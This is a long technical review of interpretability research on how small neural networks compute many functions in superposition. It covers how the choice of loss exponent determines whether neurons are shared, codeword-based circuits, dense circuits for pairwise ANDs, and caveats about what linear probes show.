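An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. In the two-feature example, M has one eigenvector along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.2, and another along (1, −1), with eigenvalue −0.2. The shared neuron reads and writes only along (1, 1).

The larger network follows the same pattern. For positive inputs, the target ReLU(x) + Mx equals (I + M)x, which is largest along the directions where M has positive eigenvalues. Fifty neurons can cover only 50 directions, so the network does best by covering the 50 that I + M stretches most and dropping the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. They also multiplied the incoming and outgoing weight matrices, leaving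 out the ReLU, and measured how well the product preserved each direction. It preserved roughly the top 50 and strongly weakened the others, with a sharp drop around the fiftieth.

The spectrum of M itself is smooth, with no gap at that point. The drop could be set by the number of neurons, which is 50, or by the number of positive eigenvalues of M, which is roughly 50. The diagonal of M is zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and about half of the 100 are positive. Repeating the measurement with a different number of neurons, such as 30, would show which number sets the cut-off.

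Entries in the product of the two weight matrices also correlate strongly with the corresponding entries of M, apart from a constant added along the diagonal, which connects each feature to its own output. Most incoming weights are zero or positive, and both matrices have only a few large entries.

This suggested a way to construct a similar network without training. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. Bhagat and colleagues factorised M in this way and used the non-negative factor as the incoming weights. For positive inputs, these neurons stay on the linear part of the ReLU, so the layer acts as a linear map and reproduces the factorisation.

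The constructed network beat the naive loss over a range of σ, and its loss fell and rose again much as the trained network's did. A solution derived from M alone can therefore produce the effect. But the constructed network's loss never fell as low as the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse. Nobody has yet worked out what else the trained weights do. The loss also depends on more than the overall size of M. When Bhagat and colleagues reduced the rank of M (the number of independent directions it acts on), the loss rose in some settings and fell in others.

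### A different solution for dense inputs

The suspicion that sparsity mattered less than expected arose because Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the value of p used to train it. Bhagat and colleagues tested every network across the whole range of p and found two different solutions.

Networks trained at p below about 0.05 learn the solution described so far. They respond similarly to all features, using a combination of neurons for each that produces about 70% of the correct value. They do well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones. Networks trained at p above about 0.2 give 50 features a neuron each and respond only weakly to the other 50. Their loss per feature stays constant on sparse inputs and falls on dense ones. Each solution beats the naive baseline in its own range, so the change between them isn't visible on a curve that only includes networks tested under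 the conditions they were trained in.

The dense solution gets below 0.0833 because the network can output the average value for each feature it ignores. ReLU(xᵢ) averages p/4, and always outputting p/4 instead of 0 lowers the expected squared error from p/6 to p/6 − p²/16, a relative reduction of 3p/8. That is 37.5% when every feature is always active, but only 0.4% at p = 0.01.

The network has no biases, but it can approximate a constant by averaging over many features, as the copying network did. Here each ignored output gets a small positive weight from every neuron. Bhagat and colleagues tested this explanation by setting the weights by hand. They gave 50 features one neuron each and used a single offset weight, tuned for each p, for all the ignored outputs. On clean labels with dense inputs, this network matched or beat the trained ones. They did not run this test with mixing.

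The dense solution is the naive solution with a correction for the average. It is therefore readable in full, but it contains no computation in superposition.

### How much the evidence settles

Shi and colleagues point out that the curves in the mixing experiments come from single runs, without reported seeds or error bars. This makes the exact position of the minimum near σ = 0.03, the alignment with the top 50 directions and the size of the gap between the factorised and trained networks less certain. It affects the central claim much less, because the equivalence with ReLU(x) + Mx follows exactly from algebra, and ten further runs have confirmed that squared error leads to the naive solution once the residual connection is removed.

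Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their baseline. The value 0.0833 is the naive solution's loss on clean labels, and they did not work out the loss when the target includes mixing. In the two-feature example, mixing raises the dedicated neuron's error from 1 to 1.12. The naive solution's loss on mixed labels is likewise higher than the baseline they plot, so the plots may understate the trained network's advantage over it.

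The original network's neurons did still serve several features each, and every output rose with its own input. But it was a mistake to treat the low loss as evidence that the layer had computed 100 functions better than dedicated neurons could compute 50, because both the mixing and the offset could also have produced a loss below the baseline. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the task with a fourth-power loss, they removed the residual connection, which eliminates the mixing, and compared their network with a version of the naive solution that already included the offset.

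## How the loss function decides whether neurons are shared

Suppose a network with two outputs can either get the first exactly right and miss the second by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so squared error favours putting all the error on one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, so a fourth-power loss favours spreading it across both.

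The naive solution to the 100-function task leaves half its outputs uncomputed in this way. A commenter on Bhagat and colleagues' analysis suggested a loss that penalizes outlier errors more. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported that with such a loss, their 50 neurons learned to compute all 100 functions about equally well.

### Changing only the exponent

The network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and a linear readout. The target for output i is ReLU(xᵢ), with no residual connection to mix in other inputs. Active inputs again take random values between −1 and 1, but each input is active with probability p = 0.02, so two are active on average. Training ran for 100,000 steps, with 8,192 input vectors per step.

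The loss is the average of the absolute error raised to a power, which was set to 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8. Squared error led to the naive solution, where the standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times the mean. For every higher power, this ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046, so the network handled all features almost equally well, and different random starts changed the ratio by at most 0.003.

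The naive solution's fourth-power loss is about 28 times the trained network's. Adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs lowers that factor only to 26. A random network's loss is 56 times the trained network's.

The naive solution still has the lower squared error, however. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot each feature's error only for inputs on which that feature is positive. This shows how well each output follows its own feature, but it leaves out interference on outputs that should be zero. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes retraining both kinds of network at p = 0.01 and counting all errors. The mean squared error was 0.00119 after fourth-power training and 0.00083 after squared-error training, so it was about 43% higher in the network that shares neurons. That network has many small errors instead of 50 complete failures.

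### Why the change happens at 2

Under squared error, an evenly shared solution can at best tie with the naive one, as the limit on clean labels showed. Higher exponents break the tie because they reward spreading interference thinly. Switch on the 100 features one at a time, each with value 1, and suppose each output responds to its own feature with a value c. By a bound proved in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the squares of the unwanted outputs must average at least c² per active feature. The squared error per active feature is therefore at least

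(1 − c)² + c²

Its minimum, at c = ½, is ½, the same as the naive solution's average.

With fourth powers, the total depends on how the interference is distributed. If it spreads evenly over the 99 other outputs, each receives about c/10, which is tiny when raised to the fourth power, and the total becomes (1 − c)⁴ + c⁴/99. The same calculation works for other exponents.

| Exponent | Average error with dedicated neurons | Lowest possible error with shared neurons | Value of c at that minimum |
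|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

These are best cases, because they assume one positive feature at a time and perfectly even interference. Real inputs are harder, since at p = 0.02 an active feature coincides with at least one other about 86% of the time. But the calculation explains why every exponent above 2, including 2.5, led to the same kind of solution.

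In an online post later in July 2026, Linda and Phil described a similar tie for networks that only store features and read them out linearly. Their smallest example has three features and two neurons, with the feature directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. When one feature is active, its own output is c and the other two outputs are −c/2, so the squared error is (1 − c)² + c²/2. This is smallest at c = ⅔, where it equals ⅓. Giving two features a neuron each and ignoring the third also gives an average error of ⅓. If the loss uses fourth powers instead of squares, the triangle's error falls to 1/27, while the error from giving two features their own neurons stays at ⅓.

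They suspected, but did not prove, that all arrangements using every neuron tie in this way when one feature is active at a time. This is true if the readout is optimal, by the same subspace argument that gives the limit for 50 neurons.

Their small training runs are consistent with this. With up to five features in two neurons and one feature active at a time, squared error produced no consistent arrangement, and feature directions often nearly coincided. The fourth-power loss produced a clear pattern that avoided positive and negative overlaps equally.

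When shared and dedicated neurons give the same loss, a minor side effect can decide which the network learns. Linda had noticed this earlier in a network trained to run many small circuits, only a few of them at a time. She added noise to the inputs, expecting training to balance spreading each circuit over many neurons against keeping the noise low. Instead, the network used almost as few neurons per circuit as it could. In the ReLU task, the side effect probably comes from negative inputs, which can switch off a shared neuron that should be on for a positive input. Dedicated neurons avoid this problem, which would explain why squared error led so consistently to the naive solution.

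### How 50 neurons compute 100 functions

The incoming weights of the fourth-power network fall into two clearly separate groups. A minority are large and positive, averaging 0.34, and the rest are slightly negative, averaging −0.02. The neurons that receive a large weight from a feature form its codeword. Every codeword contains 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

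Suppose feature j is 1 and all other features are 0. Each neuron in feature j's codeword receives about 0.34. The other neurons receive about −0.02, which their ReLUs turn into 0, so only the neurons in the codeword are active. The readout then computes each feature's output mainly from the neurons in that feature's own codeword. Feature j gets a large output because all its neurons are active, while a feature that shares one neuron with it gets a small unwanted output.

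The weights give a rough estimate of the size of this interference. The table uses six-neuron codewords, the two average weights, and a readout with the same pattern as the incoming weights, scaled so that feature j's output is 0.81.

| Neurons shared with feature j's codeword | Output |
|---|---|
| All six (feature j itself) | 0.81 |
| Two | 0.24 |
| One | 0.10 |
| None | −0.05 |

If feature j is −1 instead, its codeword neurons receive −0.34 and stay off. The other neurons receive 0.02 each, so by the same estimate every output stays within about 0.03 of zero. Keeping the outputs near zero in this case is the non-linear part of the task, and each neuron does it for about 11 features.

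The code also tolerates some collisions. Suppose feature i is 1, feature j is −1, and their codewords share one neuron. The two inputs cancel at that neuron, but feature i still has five others, so its output falls only from 0.81 to about 0.71. In the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues traced, two active features could cancel an output completely because that output depended on a single neuron.

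Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim switched on each feature of the trained network alone and found that the corresponding output rose with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, almost identically for all 100 features. They attribute this shrinkage to interference. A lower slope adds error on the active output but reduces the unwanted values on all the inactive ones. The best-case calculation predicts almost the same slope, 0.82. For an evenly shared code under squared error, it predicts a much lower slope of 0.5, because squaring gives small leaks relatively more weight.

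### Moving a codeword and replacing the readout

To test whether codewords identify features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the neuron values produced by one feature onto another feature's codeword neurons. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The largest output was always the one for the feature whose neurons received the values. So which output is largest depends on which neurons are active, not on the slight differences between their values. The test did not check whether the output's value was accurate, and it covered only one active feature at a time.

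The trained readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the incoming weights. Fifty neurons cannot preserve 100 independent numbers, so no linear map can exactly undo those weights, and the pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest in squared error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and found a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the two lists, where 1 would mean identical up to scale. Replacing the trained readout with the scaled pseudoinverse raised the fourth-power loss by 15%.

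Most of that 15% arises because the incoming weights had adapted to a slightly different readout. When a network was trained from the start with its readout constrained to be a scaled pseudoinverse of its incoming weights, its loss was only 5% above the original network's.

### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

The full description consists of the codewords and three numbers, a, b and c. Every incoming weight inside a codeword equals a, every other incoming weight equals b, and the readout is c times the pseudoinverse of the resulting matrix. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted a, b and c to the trained network's codewords. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's.

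This description has three fitted numbers, but specifying the codewords takes another 5,000 yes-or-no entries. The particular codewords matter very little, though. The researchers also generated codes without looking at the trained network, fitted the same three numbers and compared the losses. In a biregular code, every codeword has the same length and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

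| Code with five neurons per codeword | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Biregular | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Biregular, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

To reduce overlaps, a program repeatedly picked two features and tried swapping one neuron between their codewords. It kept the swap if the sum of squared overlaps over all pairs of features didn't rise. After 800,000 attempts, the best designed code slightly outperformed the trained codewords used with the same three-number description. A short recipe with no trained codewords therefore reproduces most of the network's performance.

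Low overlap matters so much because the loss uses the fourth power of the error. In the example above, sharing two neurons gives an unwanted output 2.5 times as large as sharing one. The squared error is then about 6 times as large, but the fourth-power error is about 39 times as large, so a few pairs with high overlap can dominate the loss.

If no two codewords share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can appear together in only one codeword, which also limits how long the codewords can be. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, enough for a hundred codewords of five neurons, which use 1,000 pairs, but not for a hundred of six, which need 1,500. A mixture of five- and six-neuron codewords reaches the limit at an average length of 5.45, almost exactly the trained network's average. This limit may set the trained length, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not test that.

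They point out that the trained code resembles the random sparse codes that theorists had proposed for computing ANDs with shared neurons. In concurrent work on networks that output which inputs are active, Gibson also found binary codes, and almost the same details remain unexplained in both cases.

### The remaining 13 per cent

The three-number network differs from the trained one in its exact incoming weights and its readout. Fitting every incoming weight freely, while keeping the pseudoinverse readout, lowers the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times the trained network's. Keeping the two incoming values and training the readout instead lowers the loss to 1.06 times the trained network's. The loss matches the trained network's only when the incoming weights and the readout are both free.

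Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller codeword weights, as if training reduced the load on these neurons. This relationship accounts for about 67% of the variance in the weights. The number of codewords per neuron can't be the whole reason, because the weights also vary when that number is the same for every neuron. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted free weights to a biregular code, the standard deviation of the codeword weights was about 15% of their mean, compared with 17% in the trained network. They don't know what the remaining differences do.

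The account is still unusually complete for a network whose neurons all serve many features. It predicts the effect of moving values between neurons, and a network built from it has nearly the same loss as the original. The modular-addition network remains the cleaner case, because replacing its output scores with a simple formula lowered the loss.

### Other sizes and separately trained networks

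When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored the original experiment's random embedding without the residual connection, the network learned the same kind of code. Codeword lengths, average weights and the 1.13 ratio were unchanged, and the swap test succeeded in 99.9% of cases.

They also tried an embedding with only 50 dimensions, so the network lacked both the dimensions to hold the features and the neurons to compute them separately. The spread of error across features rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below the naive solution's 1. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 embedding dimensions, the spread was 0.06. They checked only the errors at these sizes, so it isn't certain that the same codewords appear.

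In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, another team trained its own networks under both losses and measured each feature's leverage. A feature's leverage is the value recovered for it after setting it to 1, applying the incoming weights without the ReLU, and reconstructing all the features with the pseudoinverse. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the values for all features add up to the number of neurons, so in a network with 50 neurons, 100 features share a total leverage of 50.

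The fourth-power networks divided the 50 dimensions almost equally among the 100 features, with leverages between 0.48 and 0.52. In the squared-error networks, leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, as expected from the naive solution. The paper also calculates the smallest average squared interference that a linear readout could achieve while returning every feature at full strength. This was 0.06% above the theoretical minimum for 100 features in 50 dimensions in the fourth-power networks, and 19 times the minimum in the squared-error networks.

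However, evenly spread interference is not evidence of learning. Random, untrained incoming weights came within 2% of the minimum because random directions already divide the available space fairly evenly.

A second measure does separate trained networks from random ones. It gives the number of features that can be active at once before a weighted sum with a threshold is no longer guaranteed to detect every feature. The measure uses the worst feature and the worst combination of other active features. A value of 4.49 means detection is always possible with up to four active features. All networks in this table had twice as many features as neurons.

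| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Untrained | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.07 |

Training with the fourth-power loss therefore improves on a random code by one to two active features. The relative advantage shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. All the networks trained for 50,000 steps, so the largest had the least training per weight, and it is unclear whether the shrinking advantage reflects a real limit.

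The networks' outputs show a similar difference between the two losses. In at least 95% of trials with up to three active features, applying a threshold to the outputs of a 50-neuron fourth-power network identified exactly which features were active. The squared-error networks failed about half the time with only one active feature, as expected if they ignore half the features.

These tests confirm that the fourth-power network shares its neurons, but they give little evidence that it computes the required ReLU functions. Every test input was 0 or 1, and ReLU(x) equals x for both values, so a network without ReLUs could in principle pass. With four active features, a linear readout of the same code without the ReLU was exactly right in 98.5% of trials and the full network in 84.4%. The network did better only with five or more, when both had become unreliable. These results contradicted the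 team's prediction that the network would identify active features reliably over a wider range than the linear readout. A better test of the computation would include negative inputs, for which the correct output is 0.

### Why the absolute-value network shared neurons under squared error

Three differences could explain why Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network shared neurons under squared error: the ReLU on each output, the output biases, and the unequal importance of the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied only the exponent, so the explanation below rests on mathematical reasoning, not experiments.

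The output ReLU is the most likely cause, because it removes negative interference, which makes sharing better than storing only one feature. When two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, and only one is active, output ReLUs recover both exactly. The best linear readout has an average squared error of ½, the same as storing one feature and ignoring the other.

An output bias helps when a ReLU follows it. In the six-neuron example, a bias of −0.1 would cancel the interference from one shared neuron, and the ReLU would remove the negative interference. The active output would fall to 0.71, but a larger readout weight could correct most of that. Without the ReLU, a bias can only supply the offset for ignored features, which makes little difference at p = 0.02.

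Unequal importance works against sharing when the readout is linear. If errors on some features are weighted more heavily, 50 dimensions minimize squared error by representing the 50 most important features perfectly and dropping the others. The absolute-value network is consistent with this, since it has dedicated neurons for its most important features. Greater sparsity alone wouldn't produce sharing with a linear readout either, since the tie holds even when only one feature is ever active.

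Shi and colleagues caution against concluding that storing features and computing with them generally require different losses. Linda and Phil's results support this caution, because their networks only stored features and squared error still didn't favor sharing neurons. They also note that the effective loss in *Toy Models of Superposition* was not plain squared error. The readout may therefore matter more than whether the network stores features or computes with them. Training the 50-neuron network with squared error and a ReLU on each output would test this.

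## Computing every pairwise AND in a narrow layer

In the pairwise-AND task Newgas chose, a layer can have enough neurons to store its inputs but too few to give each AND its own neuron. For example, 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has ten neurons for each input but only about one for every five ANDs.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues posed the Universal-AND problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Each of m inputs is 0 or 1, and at most s of them are 1 at once. One layer of d ReLU neurons, followed by a linear readout, must compute the AND of every pair of inputs, which makes m(m − 1)/2 outputs. They designed a circuit for this task by hand, but the networks Newgas trained on it learned a different one.

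### What counts as computing an AND

The readout must be within a small tolerance ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every allowed input. If it only had to fall on the correct side of a threshold, the task would need no hidden layer. The sum ½(v₁ + v₂) − ¼ equals −¼ when both inputs are off, ¼ when one is on and ¾ when both are on, so a threshold at ½ separates true ANDs from false ones.

No weighted sum of the inputs, with or without a constant, can be within less than ¼ of the AND in every case. The sum's values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For an AND, those totals are 1 and 0. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is ¼ or more. A layer whose readout has an error below ¼ on every input must be using its ReLUs.

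If each AND had its own threshold unit, the shared layer would only have to store the inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Ball and the Box* that, for large tasks with few active inputs, a random code would then need a width of about 2 to 16 times s log m, depending on how strictly one counts errors.

### A sparse circuit designed by hand

In the circuit that Hänni and colleagues designed, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1:

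neuron = ReLU(number of active inputs in its subset − 1)

A neuron switches on when at least two of its inputs are active, but its value doesn't show which two. The readout for v₁ AND v₂ resolves this by averaging all the neurons that read both v₁ and v₂. If only those two inputs are on, every neuron in the group outputs 1. If only v₁ and v₃ are on, only the neurons in the group that also read v₃ output 1. The average is then about q, the probability that a neuron reads a given input, when it should be 0.

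A small q keeps this error small, but it also means that only about dq² neurons read both members of a pair. Hänni and colleagues set q to log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons at any width. As the layer widens, q shrinks and so does the error. They prove that a width proportional to log⁸m/ε² is enough.

That is far less than one neuron per AND only when m is very large. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs, log⁸m is about 25 billion in base 2. A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs, so the layer has at most 20 times fewer neurons than ANDs, and the factor 1/ε² shrinks that advantage. For 100 inputs, even natural logarithms give about 200,000 neurons, while one neuron per AND would take only 4,950. The proof also doesn't show that training would find such a circuit.

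### The dense circuit that training found

Newgas used m = 100, d = 1,000 and s = 3 as his standard setting, and turned on exactly three randomly chosen inputs in each example. He trained the neurons and the readout together, using a squared-error loss and weight decay.

With three inputs on, only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true. Another 291 pairs have one input on, and the remaining 4,656 have none. Newgas weighted the loss so that these three groups counted equally, which made each true AND count 1,552 times as much as each pair with both inputs off.

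Training produced neurons whose incoming weights take just two values. In a typical neuron, about three quarters of the inputs have a weight of u = 0.1 and the rest have a weight of l = −0.25, with no visible pattern to the assignment. (The actual weights have a different scale, which the readout can undo.) Positive and negative weights nearly cancel, since 0.75 × 0.1 is close to 0.25 × 0.25. Every neuron receives every input, whereas in the fourth-power network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, each feature activates only a few neurons.

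For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights for those inputs. From here on, p is the share of weights equal to u, here 0.75, and no longer the probability that a feature is active. Class A makes up p² of the neurons, classes B1 and B2 make up p(1 − p) each, and class C makes up (1 − p)². The table gives each neuron's value with a bias of 0.05 when all other inputs are off.

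| Class | Weight for v₁ | Weight for v₂ | Share of neurons | Both off | Only v₂ on | Only v₁ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56.25% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 18.75% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 18.75% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6.25% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is exactly v₁ AND v₂. When only v₁ is on, for example, A and B1 are both 0.15 and cancel, while B2 and C are both 0. When both inputs are on, only A is above zero, and the result is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

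The readout applies this formula to class averages. With 1,000 neurons, there are about 562 in class A and 62 in class C, so the readout weight for each class C neuron must be nine times as large as the weight for each class A neuron. Any other pair of inputs divides the same neurons into four classes differently, but its readout uses the same formula.

### Why other active inputs mostly cancel

The table leaves out the other active inputs. Each of them adds 0.1 or −0.25 at random to each neuron, so neurons in the same class have different values.

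On average, this interference cancels whenever the AND is false. If v₂ is off, its weight has no effect, so classes A and B1 behave the same on average, as do C and B2. The differences A − B1 and C − B2 are then zero on average, whatever else is active. If v₁ is off, A cancels with B2 and C with B1.

When both inputs are on, the formula compares neurons that have equal weights for the two inputs with neurons that have one weight of each kind. Without the ReLU, the comparison would again give zero, because 2u + 2l is twice u + l. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the two sides no longer cancel, and the circuit uses this difference to compute every AND. With a third input active, the formula's multiplier only has to change from 4 to about 3.8.

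The remaining error is random, because each class average covers a limited number of neurons. If the weights are independent random draws with the values above, the typical error with 1,000 neurons is about 0.02 for a true AND, 0.06 for a pair with one active input and 0.11 for a pair with none. Class C causes more than half of the noise in pairs with no active input, because it is the smallest class.

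Whether the dense circuit beats a network that always answers 0 depends on how the loss is weighted. The circuit's squared errors add up to about 58 per example over all 4,950 outputs. Always answering 0 gets only the three true ANDs wrong, for a total of 3, so the circuit is far worse under plain squared error. But when the three kinds of pair count equally, the circuit's average squared error is about 0.005, compared with 0.33 for always answering 0.

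The weighting has an effect similar to the fourth power in the 100-function task. Networks trained with squared error and a linear readout can therefore learn to share neurons if the loss gives enough weight to the rare outputs that should be 1.

Newgas supports his account with plots of each neuron's readout weight for a pair against its two incoming weights. The four classes appear in the four corners, with the predicted signs. He does not report rebuilding the network from u, l and p and measuring its loss, so the evidence is weaker than for the fourth-power network. In an earlier version of the work, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND*, he tried forcing the weights to two values during training, but the network converged more slowly. The two values became less distinct when he varied the number of active inputs between examples, so the exact pair of values probably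 depends on this simple set-up.

### Dense and sparse circuits compared

Newgas explains why training prefers the dense circuit by comparing the noise in the two readouts. A readout in the sparse circuit averages only about log⁴m neurons, though each one picks up little interference. A readout in the dense circuit averages all d neurons, each of which picks up more. He estimates the variance of the error, ignoring constant factors, as

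sparse circuit: s / (√d log²m)
dense circuit: s² / d

The dense circuit's variance contains an extra factor of s because more active inputs spread out the neurons' values and make the four classes harder to distinguish. The readout therefore needs larger weights, which also amplify the noise. As layers get wider, the dense circuit has less noise as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m.

Newgas calls the argument approximate, and it doesn't show which circuit is better at the size he trained. With d = 1,000 and m = 100, √d/log²m is about 1.5, less than s = 3. The sparse recipe also doesn't produce a sparse circuit at this size, because q is 0.67. If v₁ is on, v₂ is off and two other inputs are on, the readout for v₁ AND v₂ would average about 1.3 instead of 0.

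A smaller q gives a fairer comparison. If each neuron read 10% of the inputs, about ten neurons would read both inputs in any given pair. The output for a pair with one active input would average about 0.2 instead of 0, with a random error of about 0.13 in either direction. With the three kinds of pair weighted equally, the root-mean-square error would be about 0.17, compared with a similarly estimated 0.07 for the dense circuit. Much of the dense circuit's advantage at this size comes from its negative weights, which cancel the average interference. A comparison of variances leaves out this effect.

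### What happens as the layer narrows

Since the variance is proportional to 1/d, the typical error is proportional to 1/√d. It doubles when the number of neurons falls to a quarter. Newgas trained layers of 20 to 10,000 neurons and found the same design at almost every width, with more noise in narrower layers but no sudden change in the algorithm.

Even a gradual rise in error can make individual answers unreliable quite quickly, because so many of the outputs should be 0. With 1,000 neurons, the typical error is 0.11, so almost none of the 4,656 pairs with no active input would get an output above 0.5. With 100 neurons, the typical error for those pairs would be about 0.35, and several hundred would exceed 0.5, compared with three true ANDs. A trained readout can do better than this estimate by adjusting to the layer's particular weights. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of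 the U-AND* suggests checking in future work whether the measured loss follows the variance formula.

### Where the circuit gives way

The learned algorithm changes when more inputs are active at once. With 100 inputs, the shift toward other solutions begins at about 10 active inputs, particularly if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. By the variance formula, going from 3 active inputs to 10 multiplies the variance by about 11.

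One replacement simply adds the two inputs:

output ≈ 0.4(v₁ + v₂)

The 0.4 comes from minimizing the loss. If the output is c(v₁ + v₂), the squared errors for zero, one and two active inputs are 0, c² and (1 − 2c)². When the three cases count equally, the total is smallest at c = 0.4. The output is then 0.4 when one input is active and 0.8 when both are. A later threshold could still separate these two cases, but the layer only passes on a scaled sum of its inputs instead of computing ANDs. The network is still readable because this solution is easy to describe.

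In the other replacement, the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the readout is trained. Newgas also shows a network with 100 neurons and 50 active inputs, in which the weights are spread more evenly and class C is missing. He did not run a full sweep over the number of active inputs, so the figure of 10 is a rough boundary for one value of m.

### No return to one neuron per AND

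With 4,950 neurons, the layer could compute every AND perfectly with neurons of the form ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1), but Newgas found no sign of this solution at that width. Instead, the network used the additional neurons to spread each AND even more widely, so every neuron contributed to every output.

He suggests that weight decay is responsible, since it penalises the sum of squared weights and therefore favours many small weights over a few large ones. Rough arithmetic supports this. With one neuron per AND, each neuron has two incoming weights of 1 and two outgoing weights of 1, because his readout lists each pair in both orders. The squared weights, excluding biases, total about 19,800. In a dense circuit of the same width, with incoming and outgoing weights scaled to minimise the total, they come to only about 6,500. The dense circuit's typical error would be about 0.05 for a pair with no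 active input, so weight decay would have to be strong enough for the smaller penalty to outweigh that error. Training without weight decay would test the explanation. Weakening weight decay was one way to get single-feature neurons in the absolute-value experiments by Jermyn and colleagues.

This sharing can therefore arise without a shortage of neurons. The result also limits what an analyst can learn by looking for a small set of neurons or connections behind each function. Every AND in this network depends on all the neurons, and the explanation relies on averages over classes of neurons.

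### ANDs that were readable before training

Newgas also froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout. The readout weights formed a similar pattern, and the loss was higher by only a constant factor. Most of the network's ability to compute ANDs therefore didn't come from what its neurons had learned.

Hänni and colleagues had already proved a similar result for wide layers with normally distributed weights and no biases. Their readout for a pair gives a positive weight to each neuron whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign, and a negative weight to the rest. This is the same formula as A + C − B1 − B2, with the classes defined by sign. If one input is off, the sign of its weight doesn't affect the neuron's value, so the two groups cancel on average. If both are on, two weights of the same sign add up to a total further from zero than two of opposite signs,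 so the same-sign neurons have a higher average value after the ReLU.

Training the first layer did make the circuit more efficient. A comment on *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND* suggests that normally distributed weights are less efficient because some are close to zero, so a neuron contributes little to the ANDs involving those inputs. When the weights take only two values, both well away from zero, every neuron contributes to every AND. But most of what the network learned is in the readout, which has about ten million weights, compared with 100,000 in the first layer.

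This affects how researchers should interpret probes, which are readouts fitted to a trained network's activity to test whether it contains some property. A successful probe may be detecting something that an untrained network would also provide. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports such a control for a network trained to generate drug molecules. Probes on an untrained copy recovered every chemical property nearly as well, scoring within 0.036 of probes on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. The high scores reflected the architecture and the form of the input, not chemical knowledge gained in training.

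### Readable but not used

A function can also be readable from a trained layer without affecting anything the network does. In his experiment, Newgas trained the readout to use every AND. He intended the readout as a stand-in for the later layers of a larger network, but such layers might need only a few of the ANDs, and the rest would still be readable.

This may explain a puzzling observation about language models. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports that linear probes can read the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features (true when exactly one of the two is present), even when the model has no obvious use for it. As in the report's first two-neuron example, the XOR is the sum of the two inputs minus twice their AND, so if a linear readout can recover two features and their AND from a layer, it can also recover their XOR. Hänni and colleagues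 and Newgas both suggest that the XORs in language models arise this way, as by-products.

Marks also worried that readable XORs could mislead probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for v₁ using only examples in which v₂ is off. On those examples, v₁ and v₁ XOR v₂ are identical, so the probe could learn the XOR instead of v₁ and then fail when v₂ is on. Newgas argues that this is less likely than it seems because the XOR needs larger readout weights. In his example, the largest total weight on any class is 13.3 for the XOR and 4 for v₁, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would usually learn v₁.

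Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran such a test on people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes to the model's activity at the end of a person's name, then replaced the part of the activity along a probe's direction with the corresponding part for someone else. If the model used that direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade of birth.

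An ordinary least-squares probe read the birth year most accurately on the data used to fit it, with a squared error of 0.067 compared with 0.251 for a probe with a suitable penalty on large weights. But swapping in another person's activity along the least-squares probe's direction left the model's predictions about 3.7 decades from that person's birth decade, the same as with no swap. The distance fell to 2.7 decades with the penalised probe and to 2.5 with a direction trained specifically to change the output.

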